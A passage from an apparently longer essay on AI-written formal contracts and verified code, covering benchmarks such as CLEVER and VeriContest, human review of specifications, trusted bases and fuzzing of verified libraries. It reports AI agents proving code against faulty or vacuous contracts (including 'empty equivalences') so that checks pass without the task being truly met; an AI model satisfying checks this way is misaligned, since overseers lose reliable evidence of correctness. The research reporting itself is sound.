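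The same tests can check a translated contract. Serbanuta and colleagues had to restate every *VeriContest* contract in a form they could translate into Lean. They ran the new versions on the benchmark's correct and wrong outputs, and 658 of the 1,007 accepted every correct output and rejected every wrong one. The tests were inconclusive for the other 349, so the researchers relied mostly on review by an AI agent. Neither the tests nor the reviews revealed a wrong or weakened contract.

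### Running the verifier on wrong programs

One can give a broken program to the verifier instead of running it and judging its outputs. If the verifier accepts the program, the contract is certainly too weak, because the verifier has proved that a wrong program satisfies it for every permitted input.

Breen and colleagues used this check on 250 programming problems they had translated into Dafny. They tried a placeholder implementation for each problem and, in the 234 cases where their tool could do so, programs that return a constant or an empty result. None of these verified. The check tests directly for a do-nothing transfer and takes very little work. A developer can write a trivial version of each function and see whether it passes before asking an AI for the real one.

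A rejection is less conclusive than an acceptance, though, because it may only mean that a loop invariant or a lemma is missing. Code that returns a constant usually needs few annotations, so a rejection is fairly good evidence that the contract rules it out. A rejection is much weaker evidence for a broken version of a complicated algorithm, where running the postcondition on actual outputs works better.

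A contract can also exclude every lazy program and still accept a subtly wrong one. One early contract in the *AxDafny* benchmark described a set of chosen objects as a list but didn't forbid duplicates, so a solution could choose the same object twice. A language model found the omission while comparing the benchmark's 250 contracts with the original problem descriptions. It flagged 14 contracts, and Breen and colleagues revised all 14.

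Altered programs can also be misleading, because some alterations don't make a program wrong. For example, swapping the two lines that read the balances at the start of transfer makes no difference, so a good contract should accept both orders. *VeriContest* keeps an altered program's output only if it differs from the working program's. But if a problem has several right answers, a different output may still be right, so a person or a special checker has to decide which outputs are wrong.

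### Preconditions that are impossible or too strict

A mistake in a precondition can make the rest of the contract irrelevant. Suppose the bank sets a minimum transfer of 50, and someone then mistypes the maximum as 5 instead of 5,000. The precondition now includes

50 ≤ amount and amount ≤ 5,

which no amount satisfies. The verifier has to prove the postcondition only for permitted calls, and there aren't any, so every implementation passes. The do-nothing transfer now meets even the full contract. The mistake would come to light if other verified code called transfer, because the verifier would reject every such call. But if only unverified code called it, nobody might notice.

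The simplest way to rule out an impossible precondition is to find one input that satisfies it. *VeriContest* does this with test-input generators written by a language model. Verus proves that every input a generator produces satisfies the precondition of the function under test, so once the generator runs and returns an input, we know the precondition can be satisfied. The same generator supplies the inputs for Post2Exe.

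A precondition can also be possible but wrong. To judge preconditions written by an AI, Xie and colleagues compare them with the reference version in both directions. Write P for the reference precondition and P̂ for the new one. Verus must prove both of these for every input:

- P implies P̂, so the new precondition permits every valid input.
- P̂ implies P, so it permits no others.

On the ledger, P includes 0 < amount ≤ B(from). If an AI wrote 0 < amount < B(from), the proof in the first direction would fail, because Alice could no longer send her whole balance. If it wrote only 0 < amount, the proof in the second direction would fail, because that condition would permit an overdraft.

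Xie and colleagues expected preconditions to be simple enough for people to check by reading. They were mostly right, but a review by two experts found that 14 of the 1,006 needed correction. The reviewers disagreed about 13 preconditions, and all 13 were wrong, so disagreement was a reliable sign of an error.

### Comparing a contract with a reference

The comparison can cover the whole contract, as in the original Lean version of CLEVER. The AI must write a contract from a prose description and prove that contract equivalent to a reference contract written by a person. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the reference contract. When CLEVER appeared in 2025, the best systems completed both parts for only one problem.

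Sosso and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with three agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The best result was 59 of 161 problems. More than half of the reference contracts never matched any contract that Claude wrote. The researchers investigated and concluded that 80 of the 161 reference contracts were wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

Bursuc and colleagues had already found many weak or badly translated contracts in their sample of vericoding successes, but this result is much worse, and people had written these contracts with care. The evidence is strong. Sosso and colleagues based their list on Claude's runs, which also flagged an 81st problem whose contract relied on a faulty helper function. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, whose results were not used to make the list, between them traced the fault to the reference in 77 of the 81 problems. An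 earlier check with property-based testing had flagged only 18 problems in the benchmark. Gloeckle and colleagues' success rates on a translated version of CLEVER may also include proofs against faulty contracts, if the translation preserved the errors.

In 48 of the 80 cases, the person had made a mistake in using Lean. The most common mistake, in 15 problems, was writing "and" instead of "if … then". On the ledger, this would turn "if the amount is valid, the sender's balance falls" into "the amount is valid and the sender's balance falls". The second version requires every amount to be valid, so no program can meet it for an amount of −5. Another 12 contracts were missing brackets, so Lean grouped the conditions differently from how the writer intended.

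A few errors came from subtraction on Lean's natural numbers, where 100 − 130 is 0. If the ledger used these numbers and had no precondition on the amount, and Alice had 100 and transferred 130 to Bob, the postconditions would require her to end with 0 and Bob to receive the full 130. In 21 problems, the contract described the wrong task.

While trying to prove its code correct, Claude noticed such errors in 44 of the 81 faulty problems, but in 34 it wrote a program and proved that the program met the faulty contract. These proofs succeeded more often when the contract was too weak (13 of 17 cases) than when it had another kind of fault (21 of 64). When a weak contract is easy to satisfy, the agent doesn't run into the failure that would give it a reason to examine the contract.

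Comparison with a reference has its own loophole. CLEVER treats two contracts as equivalent if

for every program f, f meets the first contract on all inputs if and only if f meets the second on all inputs.

Two contracts that no program can meet count as equivalent, whatever they require. For example, the ledger contract that permits transfers to oneself would count as equivalent to one that requires Bob's new balance to be both 1 and 2. Claude produced two such empty equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the contracts input by input, or requiring a working program for each contract before the comparison counts.

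A reasonable contract can also fail to match a sound reference. By the researchers' count, Claude wrote a defensible contract for 159 of the 161 problems, but only 67 of these had a version that matched the reference. Faulty references caused most of the mismatches. In 13 problems, though, the reference was sound and the description had more than one reasonable reading. For example, one CLEVER description requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but doesn't make clear whether the month can be a single digit.

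Sosso and colleagues tried to handle ambiguous requirements by asking Claude to write a contract for every reasonable reading. They did this for 105 problems where Claude had not yet matched a reference contract using their more detailed prompt. Claude wrote 290 contracts, and 15 of them matched a reference. Listing the possible readings is useful because it makes the ambiguity visible, but it doesn't determine which reading the user wants.

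## Who writes the contract and who can read it

When a request has two reasonable readings, only the user can choose between them. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that contracts in general have this problem. Developers can test code against a contract, but they can test the contract only against what the user has in mind.

A person therefore has to read the contract and judge it. The *oversight claim* is that this is practical: someone who can't review all the code an AI writes can review a shorter contract and leave the rest to the checker. In steps:

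- The checker establishes that the code meets the contract.
- The person establishes that the contract requires what they want.
- So the code does what the person wants, as far as the contract covers it.

Relying on a person for the contract works only if the contract is much shorter than the code, the person reads it correctly, and they know what they want before they see the program.

### Contracts and code compared by length

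The ledger's transfer function doesn't fit the claim. Its repaired body has two lines, while its contract has two conditions on the inputs, three on the resulting balances and an invariant. Similarly, Lahiri's example of a function that removes duplicates from a list has one line of Python and a two-line postcondition.

Contracts save reading when a program's purpose is simpler than its method. A sorting function must return the same elements in order, and the same contract covers both a short insertion sort and a heavily optimised library routine. In Cedar, the Lean reference version is about a ninth as long as the Rust version. The repositories in *Vero* average about 63 conditions for 2,899 lines of original code, or one for every 46 lines. But the Cedar figure compares two programs rather than a contract with a program, and the *Vero* figure leaves out the definitions that the conditions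 rely on, which a reviewer also has to read.

*The Contract Discovery Bottleneck*, a programmer's blog post, contrasts reviewing four lines of contract with reviewing four hundred lines of code, numbers chosen for illustration. A contract may save very little reviewing when a program consists mainly of rules, such as one that calculates shipping charges, because the contract has to list the same rules.

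Lahiri suggests that one well-chosen invariant for a whole module can replace hundreds of contracts on single functions and so make review manageable. The ledger's rule that the total never changes is such an invariant. But a transfer that does nothing also satisfies this rule, so a contract can be short because it omits an important requirement.

### How well people read contracts

A mistake in a contract can be as small as one missing character. Lahiri describes a Dafny contract that GPT-4 wrote for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. It requires every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled this contract "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it. The contract should also require every shared element to appear in the result, which in Dafny means changing `==>` to `<==>`. Automatic checks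 on the whole set of contracts found three wrong labels and two inconsistent contracts, all of which the human reviewers had missed.

One of Lahiri's own examples has a similar gap. "Remove duplicates" could mean keeping one copy of each number, so that 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4. It could also mean dropping every number that occurs more than once, which leaves 1, 3, 4. To select the second meaning, Lahiri gives a postcondition with two parts:

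- Every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input.
- Every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result.

This rules out the first meaning, but it also accepts 1, 1, 3, 4, because neither part limits how often a number may occur in the result. A function that should remove duplicates could therefore add duplicates and still be accepted.

Missing brackets are just as easy to overlook. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, examine CLEVER's reference contract for the area of a triangle with base a and height h. Its main condition is

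a = 0 → result = 0 ∧ (a ≠ 0 → 2 × result / a = h),

where → means "implies" and ∧ means "and". It looks like two cases, one for a base of zero and one for any other base. But Lean groups "and" more tightly than "implies", so the whole condition applies only when a = 0. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, the contract accepts an area of 999. Brackets around the first case would fix it.

These examples, and the 80 faulty reference contracts that Sosso and colleagues found in CLEVER, show that people who know the notation still make and overlook mistakes, but not how often a careful reviewer would miss one. A shop owner or bank manager with no training in logic would presumably do worse.

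### Knowing what to ask for

In the blog post, a programmer asked a coding agent for a password reset feature. The agent built one that worked and passed its tests, but the same reset link could be used more than once. Nobody had written down that a link should work only once. After the programmer added this rule, a verification step rejected the code and the agent fixed it.

A reader then asked what would happen if two requests with the same link arrived at the same time. Both could check the link before either marked it as used, so both resets would succeed. This is the same kind of fault as the double refund. The programmer thought of more possible rules: the link should expire, it should not work for another account, and a reset might have to end any open sessions. Some of these are security matters, and others are product decisions that somebody has to make.

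A password reset is a very ordinary feature, but the programmer still did not know its full contract in advance. In this case, the premise that people know what they want beforehand was false. But the answer to the reader's question was obvious once the reader had asked it, so it may be enough that people can recognise the right behaviour when asked about a particular case.

### When the AI drafts and a person approves

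In the usual compromise, an AI proposes the contract and a person accepts, corrects or rejects it, as in Philipp's projects. The person no longer has to write formal notation, and the AI may suggest conditions the person would have forgotten.

If an AI writes both the contract and the code from the same reading of a request, one misunderstanding can affect both. Suppose the AI misreads one request in 20. The code can meet the contract in all of those cases, and then the verifier won't detect the mistake. If someone else writes the contract and independently misreads one request in 20, both will misread the request in only one case in 400. Two AI systems with similar training probably make some of the same mistakes, so having a second system write the contract would help less.

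*The Contract Discovery Bottleneck* includes an example from another reader. An agent wrote both a connector between two services and the tests for it, and made the same wrong assumption in both about how the services renew login tokens. All the tests passed, and the mistake surfaced only when a customer's token expired during a live session.

The blog post concludes that the approver has to contribute something the AI didn't have, such as experience with this kind of bug or a checklist from past incidents. For a reset link, the checklist would include single use and expiry. The programmer is unsure how much a different AI model would add. The post's conclusion seems right, and it means approval takes more than reading a contract and finding nothing odd in it.

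Reviewing a contract carefully before approving it also takes time. According to Anthropic, three experts reviewed each of the highest-priority bug reports in Maaz and colleagues' property-based testing project, and review took an average of one hour per bug. A single contract condition is usually shorter than a bug report, but its reviewer has to answer much the same question about what the program is supposed to do.

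The risk is greater when an AI derives the contract from existing code. In *Automated Generation of Code Contracts* (2024), Greiner, Bühlmann and colleagues trained CodeT5+, a small language model, on contracts from about 14,000 Java methods. Of the contracts it generated for five other projects, 95.3% compiled. The researchers compared its conditions by hand with the reference contracts in two small teaching projects and judged 16.3% equivalent, 51.2% stricter but valid, 9.3% weaker and 23.3% wrong. These percentages imply a sample of only 43 conditions.

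Many of the stricter postconditions copied the expression that the function returns, so they hold whether or not the code has a bug. The researchers also cite, as a correct range check, a precondition that requires a row number to be at least 0 and at most the length of an array. Java numbers array positions from 0, so if the program uses the row number directly as a position, the check permits one row too many.

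The model is now very old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

### Contracts that compile and contracts that are right

Nair and colleagues tried to measure the same gap with a current model in September 2026. They had GPT-5.6 Sol write Lean contracts from prose descriptions for 350 tasks, 189 from Verina and 161 from CLEVER, using four set-ups with different prompts and repair steps. The model produced a contract that type-checked for between 68.9% and 95.8% of the tasks, depending on the set-up and the benchmark.

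For the Verina tasks, the researchers then ran the contracts on correct and incorrect outputs. Of 756 attempts, 185 passed, 469 did not and 102 gave no result. These results don't show that most of the contracts that type-checked were wrong. In 357 of the 469 cases, the testing software itself reported an error, and in the other 112, the researchers did not have enough evidence to say that the contract was at fault.

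One of the recorded failures was a contract for removing duplicates from a list and sorting it. The contract required the output to have no repeated elements, be in ascending order and contain the same values as the input, as the task asked. It scored zero on all 20 examples because the testing software couldn't evaluate its conditions. So the study doesn't establish how often contracts that type-check also match the task.

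Comparing the text of a contract with a reference doesn't reliably show whether the contract is correct either. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a contract for an integer square root that could be proved equivalent to the reference in Lean, but it scored only 0.435 out of 1 on a measure of structural similarity.

The study's clearest result comes from a control contract that the researchers wrote themselves. Its postcondition accepted every correct output and rejected every wrong one, but its precondition excluded every input the program had to handle, much like the mistyped limits on transfers. A test that examines only postconditions would give this contract a perfect score. Nair and colleagues did not measure how often AI systems make this mistake.

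*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites studies that did find a large gap. In one, 89.5% of an agent's Lean versions of graduate-level statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the originals. In another, AI-written TLA+ models of real systems scored near 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the code. When asked to model the consensus protocol in the database Etcd, Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the paper that introduced the protocol. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd.

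Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, so they have an interest in showing that the work needs experts. Both figures are second-hand, and neither is about contracts on ordinary functions. Still, the figures are consistent with the other evidence that compiling is a much easier test to pass than correctness.

An AI can also hide a person's mistake when it formalises a statement. Tolmach and Klaus cite an example in which an AI was given the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51, when the correct value is 45. The AI translated the claim into Lean with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the Lean version can be proved. A person who saw only that the proof had succeeded would not learn of the error.

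### Asking about concrete cases

Instead of showing the user a formula, a tool can ask about a particular input on which two readings differ. TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research and two universities, does this to choose between programs. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), describe the procedure:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests for the same request.
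2. The system runs every test on every program.
3. It shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly, and asks whether a correct program should pass it.
4. It discards the programs that conflict with the answer, and can then ask about another test.

To rank the tests, the system counts how many programs pass and how many fail each one:

score = smaller of the two counts / larger of the two counts

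A test that every program passes scores 0, and an even split scores 1.

Suppose an AI has written five versions of the ledger's transfer function. All five handle a payment of 30 from Alice to Bob correctly, so a test of that payment scores 0. When Alice has 100 and sends 30 to herself, three versions leave her with 100 and two with 130. A test that she ends with 100 scores 2/3, so the system asks the user about it first. If the user agrees with the test, the system discards the two versions that create money. The user can also answer that the case is undefined, which amounts to adding the precondition `from ≠ to`. Users can settle this case in a few seconds even if they would never have thought of it themselves.

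The system can't ask about a misunderstanding that all the candidate programs share, because no test will distinguish them on that point. A bigger sample may help, but Lahiri notes that sampling becomes expensive for large pieces of code.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the method on 15 people, six from industry and nine from universities. Each participant did three short Python tasks, and in each task had to identify the one correct program out of five. They did one task without questions, one with pass-or-fail questions and one in which they had to supply the expected output.

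| | No questions | Pass-or-fail questions | User supplies the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the improvement to 64% was not. Both kinds of question significantly reduced the reported mental load, but the differences in time were not significant.

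One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. All the participants who saw 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to work it out themselves gave 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that participants might also have accepted 3 if the system had proposed it. In another task, though, the system proposed two wrong answers and everyone rejected both. A wrong reply from the user removes the correct program from the list of candidates, so the researchers consider it essential to let users skip a question.

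This is encouraging evidence from a very small study. The questions helped partly by removing some wrong programs from the choices. Because the researchers designed the study so that participants understood each task, it doesn't show whether the questions help people who are unsure what they want. In a larger experiment without human participants, answers taken from a reference program raised the share of correct first suggestions by about 46 percentage points within five questions, but real users will make mistakes that the reference program doesn't.

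The same idea works for contracts. If Q₁ and Q₂ are two candidate postconditions, a tool can search for

an input x and an output y such that exactly one of Q₁(x, y) and Q₂(x, y) is true.

The user then judges the example instead of the formula. For the two versions of the shared-elements contract, the tool could show an empty list as the result for 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, and the user would decide whether it is acceptable. Anyone can see that it isn't, although experts missed the fault in the formula. A tool could also use the list of readings that Sosso and colleagues had Claude write. For the ambiguous date format, the user would decide whether 3-04-2026 is valid. These answers settle only the cases shown, so the contract may still be weak elsewhere.

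### Translating the contract back into prose

Another method is to have a second AI describe the contract in ordinary language, so the user can compare the description with what they wanted. The second AI should not see the original request, because it might repeat the request instead of describing the contract.

The ledger's weak contract could be accurately described as "After a transfer, no account is overdrawn and the bank holds as much money as before." Even a customer might notice that this leaves out the receiver getting any money. Lahiri lists plain-language explanations of formal conditions among the kinds of interaction that researchers have largely not explored. He also recommends checking code, prose comments and formal annotations against one another.

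A translator may describe what the contract appears meant to require instead of what it actually requires. Given CLEVER's faulty contract, an AI could easily write that the area is half the base times the height, because the formula resembles that one and the function is named triangle_area. The user would then approve a description that doesn't match the contract. Replacing informative names with neutral ones should reduce this risk.

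Another AI can also turn the description back into a contract, and a verifier can then check whether the old and new contracts are equivalent. For the triangle, the new contract would require an area of 3 for a base of 2 and a height of 3, while the old one accepts 999. The verifier could therefore reveal that the translator corrected the contract's error in the description. This check compares only the two contracts, so the user still has to decide whether the description is what they want.

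### How much a stated invariant helps

An experiment from December 2026 shows how much easier it is to find a violation when someone has already stated the rule. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers bugs that break the implicit rules for how software should work. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, the researchers used 21 known bugs from four open-source projects, including the database SQLite. They gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before each fix and tried four methods, with and without the invariant that the bug violated.

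| Method | Bugs found with the invariant | Bugs found without it |
|---|---|---|
| Informal proof of correctness | 21 | 8 |
| Code review by an agent | 20 | 11 |
| Symbolic execution, which explores a program's paths with symbols in place of values | 13 (the engine confirmed 2) | 0 |
| Fuzzing | 1 | 0 |

The AI had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each. It succeeded if an input made the old and repaired versions of the program behave differently. The researchers took this as a sign that the AI had understood the violated invariant, though an input could also trigger the bug by luck.

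The scores without the invariant may even be too high, because newer models had memorized many of the older bugs. Without seeing any code, Opus 5 and later models each recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed later. Without the invariant, the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15 of all 21 bugs and five of the nine that no model recalled.

When given the invariant, the two best methods found almost everything, so the AI could usually construct an input that broke a known rule. When it failed without the invariant, the main difficulty was probably working out which rule to test. Help Net Security reports that the researchers also see forming the hypothesis from source code alone as a continuing challenge. Contracts that an AI drafts from code may therefore leave out exactly the rules that the code breaks.

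But the experiment measures bug-finding with hindsight. The researchers knew which invariant to give the AI because somebody had already found and repaired the bug. A person who writes a contract in advance doesn't know which of its conditions the code will break, and may not think of the relevant one. The AI also didn't write any of the programs, so the experiment doesn't measure the benefit for code generation. To measure that, researchers would have to ask an AI to write the same programs with and without a full contract, then compare the bugs.

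### Whether software has a specification

Lahiri expects specifications to become the main interface between people and software, because in many projects nobody will inspect the code. Proofs are becoming easier to produce, which supports this view. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. If such proofs become routine, it makes sense for people to spend their time deciding what to prove.

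Some areas already have written specifications to start from. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system in which AI agents translate published descriptions of network data formats into a specialised formal language. A compiler then turns these translations into parsers (programs that read such data) with a proof of correctness. The system has produced parsers for 20 standard formats. Because people had already agreed on these formats, the agents didn't have to find out what anyone wanted.

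Most projects have nothing comparable. In a 2024 search of public Java code, Greiner and colleagues found only 73 projects with contracts in the notation they studied. One project contained almost two-thirds of the contracts, and 47 of the 73 projects had not changed in the previous year. They cite an earlier study that found no evidence that adoption was growing. If developers have avoided contracts mainly because they take so much work, AI could quickly increase their use. But part of that work is deciding what the software should do, which an AI can't do for the owner.

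Tolmach and Klaus argue that the bottleneck has moved from proof to specification. Before proving that a queue works correctly when several parts of a program use it at once, someone has to decide which properties matter, whether memory can run out and which operations are atomic. Experts spent years on the specification for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C with a proof of correctness.

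Tolmach and Klaus also describe a success with little human specification. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Opus 5.5 to formalise one of the company's software packages in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that this is an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not show whether the code is correct, because nobody had checked the formal model or the conditions.

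Directing the work probably still takes some expertise. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a human "project manager". That account dates from when Claude Code was new, so current systems may need less help with the proofs, though not necessarily less help choosing what to prove.

The two sides mostly have different software in mind. A network format or an encryption scheme has a settled purpose that many people share. The owners of a new shop or booking system often find out what they want by using early versions, so they need contracts that can change. *The Contract Discovery Bottleneck* recommends keeping the contract as a versioned record of everything the project has learned. For example, the rule that a reset link works only once should survive when the AI rewrites the code.

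The blog post leaves open how a contract can change without quietly losing earlier guarantees. A verifier can help with this. Let P and Q be the old precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ the new ones. The new contract keeps everything the old one promised if, for every input x and output y:

- P(x) implies P′(x), so every input that was valid remains valid.
- P(x) and Q′(x, y) together imply Q(x, y), so every old guarantee still holds for those inputs.

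If the bank adds a requirement that each transfer produce a receipt, and changes nothing else, both conditions hold. If it introduces frozen accounts and forbids transfers from them, the first fails, because some transfers that used to be valid no longer are. The bank may want this change, but it removes something customers could do before, so a person should have to approve it.

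## What a proof takes for granted

Suppose the bank has the right contract for transfer, a person has approved it, and a verifier has accepted the code. The ledger can still lose money, because the proof relies on programs that nobody has proved correct and on a description of the machine and the network that may be wrong. A proof's *trusted base* is everything it relies on that has not itself been proved.

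### The layers of the trusted base

The table lists the usual layers, with a fault on the ledger that each could hide.

| Layer | What the proof assumes | A fault it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | It turns the code and contract into the right formula | It leaves one postcondition out of the formula, so a transfer that never pays Bob passes |
| Solver or proof kernel | It accepts only true statements | It reports that no counterexample exists when there is one |
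| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code does | It drops the line that reduces Alice's balance |
| Run-time library | Basic services such as memory allocation work | It reserves too little memory for the accounts, and one balance overwrites another |
| Unverified code at the edges | It passes on the right values | The web page reads "1,000" as 1, and the ledger correctly transfers 1 |
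| Operating system | Files and network calls behave as documented | It reports that it has saved the balances, then loses them in a power cut |
| Hardware | The chip carries out every instruction correctly | One flipped bit turns a balance of 20 into 148 |
| Description of the environment | The world behaves as the contract's writer thought | The network delivers a payment request twice, though the description rules this out |

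How much users must trust the first two layers depends on the tool. Dafny and Verus users must trust both the verifier and its solver, which are large programs. In Lean and Rocq (formerly called Coq), anything can search for a proof, including an AI, because a much smaller program called the *kernel* rechecks every step of the finished proof. A bug in the search can waste time but can't get a false theorem accepted.

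A kernel can have bugs too. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions in passing that a bug in Lean's kernel briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in the summer of 2026. A passing mention is thin evidence about that bug, but this kind of bug is serious because an agent that can prove one false statement can use it to prove any contract. Checking the same proof with a second, independently written kernel helps defend against this and takes fairly little extra work.

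The lower layers can have bugs too. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's researchers, in the same project as the 21 known bugs, found new ones in the Rust compiler, in macOS and in the part of Linux that checks small programs before they run inside the kernel. They also found a flaw in the update process of Caliptra, a security component for chips, that could have let it run firmware it had not verified.

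A careful project publishes the assumptions behind its proofs. The Ethereum Foundation did so for Lean proofs about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The proofs show that some of SP1's internal rules match the instructions of RISC-V, an open processor design. The listed assumptions include the official description of RISC-V, the tools that translate this description and SP1's Rust code into Lean, any later processing of the translated code, and the theorem statements with their axioms. Lean's run-time system would be on the list for a program written in Lean, but it is not on this one because nobody runs these proofs as programs.

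### What earlier tests of verified software found

Researchers were testing these assumptions long before AI systems wrote verified code. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang et al., 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Yang and colleagues compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

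One of them was CompCert, a C compiler whose developers had proved most of its translation steps correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts that Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes but found some in its unverified front end, which reads the C source. CompCert's developers responded by extending the proof. Yang and colleagues then tested the development version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code.

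Csmith also found that CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit: instructions have only 16 bits for certain numbers. The compiler could therefore produce an instruction with a number too large to fit, even though its proof was valid. The assembler, which runs after the compiler, caught the error.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) is a similar study of three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. It reports 16 bugs, found through code review and testing. None were in the distributed protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the *shim*, the unverified layer that connects the proved code to files and the network, and the other five were in specifications and verification tools.

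Many of the shim bugs came from wrong assumptions about the outside world. Chapar keeps copies of data on several servers, and its shim let a duplicated network packet make those copies inconsistent. Verdi could lose data if the machine crashed while saving a snapshot. One of the tool bugs was more alarming, because interrupting the verifier at the wrong moment could make it report success for an incorrect program.

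These two studies are good evidence that proof removes bugs where people apply it. They also suggest looking for the rest in a project's shim, which is usually new and has few users. Millions of people use a mainstream compiler or operating system, so someone else has probably already run into its common faults. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit for these boundaries that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

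### Fuzzing a compression library that AI agents had verified

The author of *Lean proved this program was correct* repeated this kind of test on AI-written code. Ten AI agents had built and verified lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, without human help. One of its main theorems is that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data.

This contract is weak on its own because two functions that copy the data without compressing it would satisfy it. It also covers only files that lean-zip compressed, but an attacker can send any file. Other proofs in the project cover parts of the standard compression format.

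The author first removed all the theorems and documentation so that the tester, a Claude agent, wouldn't give up early because it knew the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, roughly 105.8 million runs in total, and also wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks on zlib. It found two faults.

| Fault | Where it was | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
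| Too little memory reserved for incoming data | Lean's run-time system | Make the program write past the end of the reserved memory |
| No check on a file size stated in an archive | lean-zip's archive reader, which had no proofs | Crash the program by making it run out of memory |

The first fault is an overflow. To store n bytes, Lean's run-time system reserves n + 24, the extra 24 being for its own records. On a 64-bit machine this sum wraps around to zero at 2^64. If a file claims that its contents take up 2^64 − 1 bytes, the sum is

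(2^64 − 1) + 24 = 23 (modulo 2^64),

so the system reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read up to 2^64 − 1 bytes into them. An archive of 156 bytes is enough to trigger this. The fault was in every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, so it affected other Lean programs as well. A fix was pending when the author described it.

The second fault starts with the same field. The archive reader tries to allocate as much memory as the file specifies, even if that is several exabytes (billions of gigabytes). The ordinary unzip program first compares the stated size with the actual length of the file. The same check in the archive reader would have stopped both attacks, but other programs could still have triggered the run-time fault.

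The agent found one fault in unproved code, one in the run-time system and none in the proved code. That is an impressive result for lean-zip, but the proofs don't fully explain it. Lean is memory-safe, so even an unverified compression library in Lean would avoid most of the faults that a fuzzer finds in C. The fuzzers mainly looked for crashes and memory errors, so they could have missed a function that silently returned the wrong data. The theorem about compressing and decompressing rules out that kind of mistake.

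### Proofs about compiled code

One way to shrink the trusted base is to prove properties of the machine code instead of the source code. Compiler bugs then don't invalidate the proof, because it covers the code the compiler actually produced.

C++ leaves the meaning of some code undefined, and the compiler may then do anything with it. Category Labs found such code in one of Monad's storage features while proving properties of the C++ source, after an ordinary review by Claude had missed it. A proof about the machine code doesn't need a rule for undefined C++, because each machine instruction has a much more definite meaning.

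Leip (2026) makes the same argument in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* and adds that the same method works for any compiler or language. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 believe they have published the first machine-checked proof covering a complete Linux process running a 64-bit x86 program, including the standard C library. Experts guided AI models through the work. The x86 instruction set is harder to describe than RISC-V but far more common.

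Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, used compiled code for the largest project of this kind so far, which they published in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that it took a few weeks.

The libraries were already part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. For each library, someone had written one or more *entry points*, small programs that pass arbitrary bytes to the library. The project went roughly as follows:

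1. Compile the library and an entry point into a single RISC-V program.
2. Turn the fuzz test's expected outcome into a formal property of that program.
3. Have Claude write a proof, and have Rocq's kernel check it.
4. If the code has a bug, have Claude repair it and prove the new version.

The contract for each entry point was essentially this:

for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

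Claude proved the property for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to the headline of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. That is about 750,000 lines per entry point. People won't read these proofs, and don't need to if the kernel that checks them is sound.

Claude found hundreds of hidden bugs, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report. One was a counter that could fall below zero during decompression and cause the program to write outside its memory. Another was in an image decoder and appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, a combination that fuzzers rarely try. Others included a flaw in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files, and a logic error that let users bypass a limit on file downloads.

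The aim was to verify libraries that people had written years earlier, so this was not contract-first generation. Reports differ on who wrote the contracts. РБК-Украина credits Claude with turning the fuzz tests into specifications, while EconoTimes credits Anthropic. Either way, the requirements came mostly from existing tests. This avoids much of the difficulty of finding out what people want, because almost everyone agrees that a program should not crash.

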